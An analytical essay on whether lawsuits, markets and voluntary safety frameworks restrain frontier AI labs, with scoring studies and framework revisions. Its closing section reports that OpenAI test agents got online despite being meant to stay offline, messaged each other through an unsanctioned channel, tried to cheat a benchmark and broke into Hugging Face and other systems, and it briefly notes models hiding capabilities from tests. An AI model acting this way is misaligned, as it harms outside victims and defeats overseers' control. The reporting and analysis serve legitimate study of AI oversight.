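Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI on 29 September over the attack on Hugging Face. It accuses OpenAI of breaking California's laws on computer access and unfair competition (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group says OpenAI switched off the agents' cyber safeguards and gave them tasks they couldn't solve as intended, and that its staff either knew about the break-in or deliberately ignored it. A California law passed in 2025 prevents OpenAI from defending itself by saying the AI acted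 on its own.

The suit doesn't depend on whether an AI agent is a product, but it has another weakness. LASST's own computers weren't attacked. It says it was harmed because it had to divert staff from their normal work to educate regulators and the public about the attack, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. A judge may decide that this harm is too indirect. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

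Hugging Face has the more obvious claim, but Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* notes that it is not part of the case and worked with OpenAI to deal with the breach. Companies often have good reasons to cooperate rather than sue. But when victims don't demand compensation, even if the law entitles them to it, the lab pays less than the cost of the harm it caused.

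Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026). He also wants consumer protections, including a ban on offering ChatGPT to children in Florida.

LASST and Uthmeier are asking courts to restrict what OpenAI does. Sacks sees liability as a cost that a lab weighs for itself, but the order Florida wants would bar OpenAI from proceeding without outside approval, even if it was willing to pay for any damage. Relying on existing law could therefore produce something close to the approval process Sacks opposes, with a state judge in charge.

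OpenAI's defence gives Sacks some support, though. The company has pointed out that it published a technical report on the incident, slowed its development and held back a model that didn't meet its safety standards. A record of caution is useful in court, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives a lab a reason to build that record.

Khan also raised the possibility of criminal cases. These could partly solve the judgment-proof problem, because an executive can go to prison even if the company has no money left. Shavell makes the same point about criminal penalties in general, but notes that they are costly for society to impose. Prosecutors would also usually have to prove that someone acted knowingly or recklessly, which would be difficult if a lab had sincerely underestimated the danger.

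### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that when a lab causes a small accident, courts should make it pay for the damage, plus punitive damages for the much larger disaster it risked. The lab would then have to take the risk of that disaster into account, even though it could never pay for the disaster afterwards.

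The $1 trillion lab in the earlier example has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. It could pay for at most $1 trillion of the harm, so the expected unpaid harm is 1% of $9 trillion, or $90 billion. If the same conduct has a 10% chance of causing a near miss, such as an agent that escapes but does little damage, a court could make up the difference by charging $900 billion for a near miss. That would raise the lab's expected loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, the same as society's. The lab would then spend $30 billion on waiting.

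But if the chance of a near miss were only 5%, the court would have to charge $1.8 trillion, more than the lab is worth. In this example, the scheme can cover the full risk only if a near miss is at least nine times as likely as the disaster. Weil accepts that his approach wouldn't work well if people at the labs expected warning shots to be rare. Other safeguards are also most likely to miss a disaster that comes without warning.

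A lab might also prevent the near misses without preventing the disaster. For example, it could cut its test agents off from the internet, which would stop embarrassing escapes but do nothing to make the model safe for customers. Weil would therefore base the punitive damages on how closely the small accident is connected to the larger risk. A lab would pay more if the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also prevent the disaster.

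Courts would struggle to calculate the penalty because a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and experts' estimates differ enormously. If the jury thought the chance was 0.1% instead of 1%, the penalty would be a tenth as large. A penalty of hundreds of billions of dollars would also give a lab a powerful reason to hide a near miss. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could counter this by imposing extra damages on labs that fail to investigate or disclose the harm they cause.

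Weil's plan would require large changes to the law. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* acknowledges that current American law greatly limits punitive damages and requires victims to prove negligence. Weil would replace negligence with strict liability and require labs to carry more insurance as their models became more dangerous, according to Harvard College (2026).

Compulsory insurance would make a lab pay for risks in advance. If an insurer could cover the whole $10 trillion disaster, a fair premium for a 1% chance would be $100 billion. The lab would wait, since waiting costs only $30 billion. It wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would cover harm that it wouldn't otherwise have to pay for.

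However, no insurer could pay $10 trillion, and Weil accepts in Noema that an AI disaster could exceed any plausible insurance policy. Compulsory insurance would help most with harms that a lab could not pay for but the insurance industry could. That could make a real difference for a young lab with few assets, but less of one for a lab worth $1 trillion.

Insurance can also make a company less careful. Shavell imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of insurance for its nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the company trains its operators, better training won't lower the premium. The company may then train them less well than if it had no insurance and could lose its $200 million. An insurer could fairly easily check whether a lab monitors its agents, but whether the lab's researchers take warning signs seriously would be much harder to tell.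 Embedded evaluators might help.

Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, adds that such requirements can shut out companies that should be allowed to operate but have few assets. A careful start-up might be unable to afford insurance, so making it compulsory could protect large labs from competition, much as Sacks fears an approval process would.

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about how far to rely on liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that liability should be the main tool for governing frontier AI because it directly addresses the harm that labs impose on other people. Ramakrishnan also argued in 2024 for regulating AI through liability, partly because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet appeared. He now says they are emerging, and that labs need legally required oversight before harm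 occurs as well as liability afterwards.

### What customers can punish

Customers can act much faster than courts. A company whose AI agent deletes its files can cancel its subscription the same day without proving negligence.

Ramakrishnan cites research finding that companies fear the damage a lawsuit does to their reputation more than the money they might have to pay. This supports Sacks, because a lab could then have good reason to avoid a case it would probably win. However, one of the studies was about companies that committed fraud, and people have more reason to avoid a company that might defraud them than a lab whose model helped a criminal attack somebody else.

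The July attack's effect on OpenAI's business would help show whether customers punish a lab for harming an outsider. That effect is hard to measure because OpenAI was a private company and didn't have to publish its revenue or user numbers regularly. Press figures from unnamed sources need particular caution, since the source may be an investor or executive who wants the business to look healthy.

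Even if reliable figures showed that OpenAI's revenue rose, which would mean most customers stayed, the company could still have lost business because of the attack. If revenue had been growing by 10% a month and the attack drove away 3% of OpenAI's business, revenue would still have risen by almost 7% that month. Measuring the damage would require knowing how fast the company would have grown without the attack.

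Customers can also put pressure on a lab only if they have a safer one to switch to. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic and Google reported that their own models had gained unauthorised access to other systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Business Today. A business that left OpenAI because of the attack could have switched to a lab with a similar problem. When all the leading labs have the same fault, customers can punish it only by using less AI.

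Customers may also reward the abilities that make a model dangerous, such as skill at finding weaknesses in software. They can push a lab to make such a model reliable, but most of them also want it to become more capable soon.

### What investors can punish

Investors have more influence than customers over a lab's decisions before release, because training a frontier model costs far more than most labs earn from their existing products. If investors believed a training run was likely to end in ruinous lawsuits, they could refuse to fund it.

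But investors can't lose more than they put in. Someone with $1 billion in a lab loses $1 billion if a disaster bankrupts it, whether the public loses $1 trillion or $10 trillion. If proceeding with a risky model would raise the value of a $1 trillion lab by 5% but add a 1% chance of bankruptcy, its investors would gain about $40 billion on average. Investors who also own shares in banks, hospitals and thousands of other companies would have more reason to object, since a disaster could damage those too. But such investors usually have little say in how any one company is run.

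Investors' reaction to the July attack is hard to judge from outside because OpenAI had no public share price. A private company's valuation changes mainly when it raises money or its owners sell shares, and many other things may have changed by then. A higher valuation after the attack wouldn't necessarily mean that investors ignored it. They might have expected it to cost OpenAI money but thought the company's newer models were worth far more. Some might even have been impressed that OpenAI's agents could break into another company.

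The share sales that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning would force both companies to reveal more. Before such a sale in the United States, a company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission that includes audited accounts, the main risks to the business, important lawsuits and any known trends likely to affect its results. The company doesn't have to mention every accident, but it must not leave out required information that a reasonable investor would consider important. A lab that faced lawsuits because its agents had broken into another company would probably have to disclose both the break-in and the lawsuits.

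Investors who buy the shares can sue if the document is seriously misleading, and the company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable unless they investigated properly, so they have good reason to ask about incidents that a lab would rather not discuss. An accident shortly before the sale could delay it or lower the price, so a lab may be especially careful in those months.

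A planned stock market listing can also push a lab to move faster. Suppose investors value a lab at 20 times its annual revenue. If holding back a model cuts that revenue by $1 billion, the lab's value falls by $20 billion. A 1% chance of paying $50 billion in damages has an expected cost of only $500 million, so the lab would have a strong financial reason to release the model before selling its shares. If a rival is also about to go public, the lab that looks less advanced may raise less money for its next model.

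Disclosure rules protect investors and benefit the public only indirectly. A lab can warn that its models might cause catastrophic harm and still build them. If every lab publishes a similar warning, investors can't use it to tell a careful lab from a reckless one. The warning may also protect the lab from claims that it misled investors, without making anyone else safer.

### Which harms these pressures reach

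Liability, customers and investors reinforce each other when a model harms the person using it. The victim can sue and cancel her subscription, and investors will worry about both. These pressures restrain a company less when the victim is someone who doesn't use the model, and least when the harm is larger than the company's value.

| Harm | Liability | Customers | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot or agent harms its own user | Fairly strong for physical injury, weaker for financial loss | Strong | Strong, because lawsuits and lost sales reduce profits |
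| Agents attack another company during a test | Possible under negligence or computer-crime law, if someone sues | Weak unless customers fear similar attacks | Uncertain |
| A criminal uses a model for an attack that the lab could afford to pay for | Uncertain, because cause and carelessness are hard to prove | Weak | Depends on the risk of a lawsuit |
| A disaster costs many times what the lab is worth | Limited to the lab's assets | Limited to its future business | Limited to what they invested |
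| A lab's progress makes its rivals hurry | None | Often reward the faster lab | Often reward the faster lab |

Sacks's argument is reasonable for a cyberattack that does $50 billion in damage, provided victims can prove their claims. It is much weaker for the dangers that worried the July signatories, because nobody can sue a lab simply for making its rivals hurry, and no court could collect full damages for a loss of control of AI. A lab's caution about these dangers depends much more on what its leaders believe and whether they keep their promises.

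## Whether companies kept their voluntary commitments

When courts and customers give a lab little reason to be careful, the public has to rely on the lab's own promises. AI companies made written promises to the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and researchers have compared both sets with what the companies later published. Several labs have since rewritten their promises about when they would stop, the promises that mattered most for the pace of development.

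### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a set of voluntary commitments at the request of the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- have staff and outsiders attack their models in order to find dangers (red-teaming);
- share information about risks with governments and with each other;
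- protect unreleased model weights from outside thieves and disloyal staff;
- encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities, for instance by paying rewards;
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for instance with watermarks (provenance);
- report publicly on what their models can do and how safe they are;
- do research on the risks of AI to society;
- use AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

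Testing takes time, but none of the eight promises required a company to slow down.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the three-page White House commitments left a great deal open. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that stayed a little behind the leaders arguably had no obligations under it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. Nobody defined what evidence would count as compliance, and the White House set up no way to check.

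Wang and colleagues tried to check anyway. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the document's wording, and answered them for all 16 companies from material the companies had published by the end of 2024. One question was whether a company empowered its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with abuse of its products. A company earned the point if it named such a team and its documents indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

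The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 76.7%. Apple came last with four points (13.3%), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies averaged 92.2% on their promises about provenance but only 17% on those about protecting model weights. Part of this gap comes from the scoring. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, so they got full marks for provenance by default. The eight that did make them averaged 83.9%. The average for weight security includes every signatory, even those that largely don't develop models and so had few weights to protect.

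Even allowing for this, the security scores are poor. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) each earned two of the three available points. Only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme for catching insiders who might steal model weights.

Commercial incentives may explain some of the pattern. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Most of the companies that made images or audio had joined an industry group that sets provenance standards, and customers can see the result. Securing model weights costs money and impresses few customers, since they can't tell whether a company is doing it.

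### What a score of zero means

The study's main weakness is that it gives no credit for unpublished work, although only one of the eight promises was to report to the public. A company could have excellent defences against theft but not disclose them, perhaps because a description would help thieves. It would score zero even if it had kept its promise, because the researchers would have found no evidence.

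This excuse works better for some promises than for others. Each point for weight security went to at least one company, so a lab can evidently disclose something without revealing its defences. The excuse hardly works for rewards to outsiders who report vulnerabilities, because outsiders can't respond to an offer they haven't heard of. Companies averaged 34.4% on that promise and eight scored zero, which is probably the study's best evidence that companies left a promise unfulfilled.

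Asking the companies directly produced similar results. According to Wang and colleagues, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä questioned the seven original signatories for MIT Technology Review on the first anniversary of the commitments, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarks, but less on sharing information and on reporting by outsiders.

The scoring was also generous in places. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies earned a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum because they had joined a consortium run by a US government institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements that gave the government non-public access to their models.

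Even a perfect score wouldn't have shown that the promises changed anything, because a company may have done the same work without signing. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for companies building the most advanced models, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten. The forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, which may have helped. But its members are also large companies that would have had safety staff and technical reports in any case. To show whether promises change what companies do, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making a promise, what they have done to fulfill it and whether they would have done it anyway.

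### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies made a promise much more directly related to pace. Each signatory would explain in a published safety framework which risks it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models' risks below that level. It would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not do this.

Anyone can check whether a company published a framework, so failures to publish one are the clearest broken promises in the record. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve signatories had published one and six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute reviewed them in June 2026 for its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

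Judging the frameworks that do exist is harder. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They marked each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary), and firm wording ("we will") earned more than loose wording ("we may consider"). The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions.

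| Dimension | What it covers | Median score | Score for combining the best clauses of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | How the company finds dangers, including ones nobody has foreseen | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk the company accepts and which measurements show that there is too much | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Which safeguards the company uses and how it checks that they work | 21% | 54% |
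| Risk governance | Who decides, who advises, and who can challenge or audit the decision | 20% | 75% |

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, Google DeepMind 20%, and xAI 16%.

These marks look very low partly because the standard is high. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational, and nuclear engineers have had decades to learn from accidents. The researchers also had to make many judgement calls, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that came third.

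However, a company that copied its peers' best clause on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from companies' choices, at least about what to put in writing. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow practices from banks and airlines. Seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention internal audit. The low scores for risk analysis are easier to excuse, because perhaps nobody yet knows how to measure some of these risks.

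### Promises too vague to break

Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its commitments, which is the most serious problem Stelling and colleagues found. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them.

Suppose a company writes that it may consider pausing development if a model poses a severe risk. Almost any company could keep this promise in almost any circumstances. If the model found dozens of unknown flaws in widely used software during testing, executives could discuss a pause for ten minutes and then release the model. They would have kept the promise because they considered a pause, and no one could show that the risk was severe by the company's standard because the company hasn't defined "severe".

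Most of the frameworks make pausing more or less optional, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". This is weaker than what the same companies said at the Seoul summit, which was that they would not develop a model whose risks they couldn't control.

Companies have reasons to word their commitments loosely. A company that commits to a particular test in 2024 may find by 2026 that models can pass it without being dangerous, or that they can recognise the test and hide what they can do. Detailed promises may also expose a company to lawsuits. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility can be sensible when nobody is sure which precautions work. But it also makes a framework much less useful to everyone outside the company. The researchers conclude that the frameworks may work better for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

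The frameworks are clearer about who decides. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on describing how the company would choose whether to go ahead. In most cases, though, senior executives make the decision. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". A safety advisory group makes recommendations, but the leadership can act without it. OpenAI does better than most on board oversight, because a board committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse them.

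A company can also publish a good framework and then ignore it. In its framework, xAI promised to share the results of its safety tests, but it released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which labs normally publish such results. Stelling and colleagues graded only what companies had written, so their scores may be too high for companies that don't keep their commitments and too low for those that do more than they say.

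### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The *AI Safety Index* covers companies' practices as well as their frameworks. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered public evidence on 37 indicators, such as outside testing and protection for whistleblowers, and sent the companies a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas.

Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI's grade had fallen from C+ in the previous edition and Meta's had risen from D, but the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new expert had joined the panel. A small change in a grade may therefore be weak evidence of a change in behaviour.

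No company got better than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The panel also noted OpenAI's statement in its questionnaire that outsiders finished testing its model only after some period of broad use inside the company. A lab can therefore keep a promise of outside testing before release even if its staff have already been using the model for some time.

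Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long urged aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its experts share that concern, so a different panel might well have given higher grades. The ranking is more trustworthy than the grades, because the experts' general pessimism should lower every company's grade.

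Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises companies with open-weight models. It told Axios that its customers can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that models anyone can examine are a check on that risk.

This is a reasonable complaint about some indicators. An open-weight developer can't monitor what people do with copies on their own computers, so an assessor who expects monitoring will always mark it down. Mistral's point about concentrated power is close to Zuckerberg's. But openness doesn't explain why Mistral never published the framework it promised in Seoul, since Meta and OpenAI have released open-weight models and have frameworks.

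The three assessments ask different questions, which is why the same company can look respectable in one and dreadful in another.

| Company | White House promises, to December 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall practice, to June 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | C |
| Google (Google DeepMind) | 76.7% | 20% | C |
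| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | None published | F |

OpenAI scored 83.3% on whether it had published some evidence of keeping a loosely worded promise, and 33% on whether its framework would satisfy someone used to nuclear safety. Google DeepMind and Meta swap places between the last two columns because Stelling and colleagues counted only explicit commitments, while the institute also gave credit for things such as safety research. But Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places in all three assessments, so companies seem to differ in how seriously they take their promises.

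### How the labs rewrote their promises to stop

Changes in the companies' frameworks are better evidence of what happens to a promise once keeping it would be expensive, which neither Wang's scores nor Stelling's measure. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own as their models approached specified dangers.

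Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because its pledge had been the firmest. In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause on its own. One of the institute's experts described the new position as a mere "consideration" of a pause that depends on competitors. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a rival.

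Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. This is the collective action problem from the race models, and Anthropic believes it faces that problem itself.

Anthropic's old pledge was not quite as firm as it sounded, because the policy already said that if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small and "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Version 3.0 made this exception, previously a minor part of the policy, central to it.

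OpenAI had introduced a similar exception in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. If another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, determine that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The implied reasoning is again that a lab achieves little by holding back alone. The conditions are sensible, but outsiders could easily check only the public announcement, and OpenAI would judge whether it had met the others.

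OpenAI dropped another commitment. The first version of its framework, from December 2023, promised that a team would look for new kinds of risk, because its existing list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". When Stelling and colleagues read the later framework, they found no such process at OpenAI or any other company.

Stelling and colleagues compared versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, both from 2025, and found that the company had changed the wording in several places.

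| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety cases, which are written arguments that a model is safe enough | The company "will" update them through red-teaming and new threat models | The company "may" update them if it thinks monitoring after release makes this necessary |
| AI that accelerates AI research | Progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | Progress substantially faster than "historical rates" |
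| Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Competitors | No provision for justifying a release by comparison with them | The company may take account of how much risk it adds relative to them |

The second row matters because people can check a factor of two against evidence much more easily than they can check "historical rates." In 2026, METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled in speed. That estimate used a different baseline and came from METR's work at Anthropic, so it wouldn't have settled whether Google DeepMind had crossed its own factor-of-two threshold, but it would have given people a figure to debate.

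Google DeepMind had already warned in version 2.0 of its framework that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other organisations took similar measures, since one company's precautions would protect society only if the others took them too. Anthropic gave nearly the same reason. Meta's threshold also takes other companies' models into account, because a model crosses it only if it would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. A model only as dangerous as one already on sale would not cross it.

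Stelling and colleagues warn that companies' standards of this kind can weaken together. Suppose the most dangerous model available carries a 1% chance of disaster, and three labs each promise that a new model will add at most one percentage point to the risk of the most dangerous model already available. Lab A releases a model with a 2% chance, lab B follows with 3%, and lab C with 4%. The risk has quadrupled even though every lab has kept its promise.

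The Frontier Model Forum takes the opposite view, arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. The Forum is right about this disadvantage, but making commitments depend on what competitors do lets the least careful company lower the standard for the rest.

### Competitive pressure or learning

A lab may rewrite a promise because it has learned something, or because keeping the promise would let rivals get ahead. Nobody had run a safety framework before 2023, so some of the first thresholds were bound to be badly placed or impossible to measure. The two motives should usually be distinguishable, because a lab that is learning will probably tighten some rules while it loosens others, explain what it found out, and make the changes before a particular model makes them necessary.

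By these standards, xAI's revision looks bad. Its draft framework of February 2025 set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, and in August it published the final framework with those thresholds removed. It also replaced "would" with "may" throughout, and changed a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately into a statement that it might do so. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification, though xAI may have decided that the thresholds were poor measures of danger.

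Google DeepMind's revision is more mixed, because the new framework is broader as well as vaguer. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with extending it to manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment. A company acting only under pressure would have had little reason to do this. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the vaguer parts either, but they caution that a company may strengthen its internal procedures even as it simplifies what it publishes.

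Anthropic explained the changes to its framework at length, which Stelling and colleagues consider a better way to revise one. The company described the competitive pressure it faced, leaving little doubt that competition was a large part of the reason for the changes.

The decision may still have been reasonable. In the two-lab example, a lab that waits while its rival proceeds ends up worse off and prevents little harm. A lab that promises unconditionally to wait is therefore promising to act against its own judgement, and the promise won't influence rivals who don't believe it. It is at least honest for the company to replace that promise with a more modest one that it intends to keep.

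But the change counts against Sacks's claim that caution is good business. Anthropic has built its reputation on safety, came first in the *AI Safety Index*, and has customers who presumably value that reputation. It was probably better placed than any other lab to keep an unconditional promise, yet it decided that it could not. A defender of self-restraint can fairly answer that Anthropic withdrew a promise rather than its safeguards, and that the market still rewards it for those. But that leaves open what Anthropic would do if its safeguards became as burdensome as the promise.

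A promise that depends on what rivals do can be useful when two labs would each wait if the other did. But most of the revised clauses let a lab relax its precautions when a rival has weak ones, without obliging it to stop when a rival stops. The Future of Life Institute found the same problem with 2026 statements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive that they would support a slowdown under the right conditions. All three wanted other leading companies, including Chinese ones, to stop at the same time on verifiable terms. None offered to go first or said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

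### OpenAI's rewrite of August 2026

The latest large revision began in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it first set out in 2023. It said the changes were part of a wider tightening of standards, not solely a response to the Hugging Face attack.

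The measures OpenAI described are stricter than its earlier practice. They include adding safeguards earlier in development and isolating risky work from the network. A new monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that this monitoring requires about 20% additional computing. Committing that computing power is a more convincing sign of intent than any wording, because a lab could otherwise use it to train models or serve customers.

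OpenAI also did not change its threshold to accommodate Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated the model Critical for cybersecurity under the company's existing framework. With Grok 4, by contrast, the thresholds disappeared after the model had passed them.

Even so, a company that rewrites its rules just as they begin to apply to its models has an obvious incentive to make the new ones easier to meet. The people who apply the rules matter too. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even if both sides agreed on the facts, outsiders would find it hard to judge such a reorganisation, since a company can reduce a team's influence without changing its name, or drop the name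 and spread its members through the company.

### What the promises changed

The Seoul promise almost certainly led some companies to write frameworks they would not otherwise have written. Bengio and colleagues report that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025. Frameworks also gave labs a reason to act before they were sure of a danger, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did when they strengthened their safeguards against biological weapons. Without a written threshold, a lab could more easily have waited for proof.

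Outside assessments may also put pressure on companies, mainly those that care what their critics think. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's questionnaire was already influencing discussions inside companies. He has an interest in believing this, but five of the nine companies did fill it in, whereas few had wanted to at first. xAI, which had returned it in the past, did not do so this time and received an F shortly afterward.

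Labs have sometimes kept to their limits when it cost them money. The institute's report describes how Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The same report records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once prohibited military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic thus chose to give up a broad restriction and then to defend a narrower one, even though it lost the contract.

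The underlying weakness of voluntary commitments, including those that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, is that companies can change them. California can now fine a company for violating its own framework, but the company still writes the framework and can rewrite it.

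## When companies slowed down in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta stopped training runs, delayed products or kept a model from the public, though no court or regulator had ordered them to. Promising to be careful is easy until a lab has to give something up, and all three did. Most of these decisions followed an attack that OpenAI's own agents carried out in July.

### The attack on Hugging Face

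OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and meant to keep them offline. The models got online anyway and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and, according to Fortune (2026), four other services.

Nobody had told the agents to break in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they were mainly trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks shared ideas through a channel OpenAI hadn't given them, then searched other companies' systems for answers, but the break-in didn't improve their scores.

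In a separate post on long-running models, OpenAI writes that earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they hit a barrier, while a newer model often kept trying. Customers want that persistence in an agent that works for hours on its own, so a lab has a commercial reason to train for it.

Hugging Face detected the attack first. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI linked the alert to the intrusion on 20 July and announced the link the next day.

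In late May, an internal team at OpenAI had already noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. They repaired the affected system and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were online again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

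Some people at OpenAI knew about the problem, but those who decided to restart the tests did not understand it. This weakens the argument that labs should make the decisions because they know their models best.

OpenAI also believes, based on later testing, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. A lab has to reduce some safeguards to find out what a model can do. But if OpenAI is right, it already had effective safeguards and had not found a way to use them in tests that put outsiders at risk.

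### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI first responded by stopping its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research systems. It restored limited access to these capabilities fairly quickly. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning was in addition to these restrictions.

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. A significant number of research jobs still had to be moved to safer systems, and the largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while smaller ones continued.

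OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, saying its new safety and security requirements were in place. If the hold began when OpenAI discovered its role in the attack, it lasted just under six weeks. On 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also slowed down because of Astra's possible cyber capabilities, restricting the model on 7 August. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

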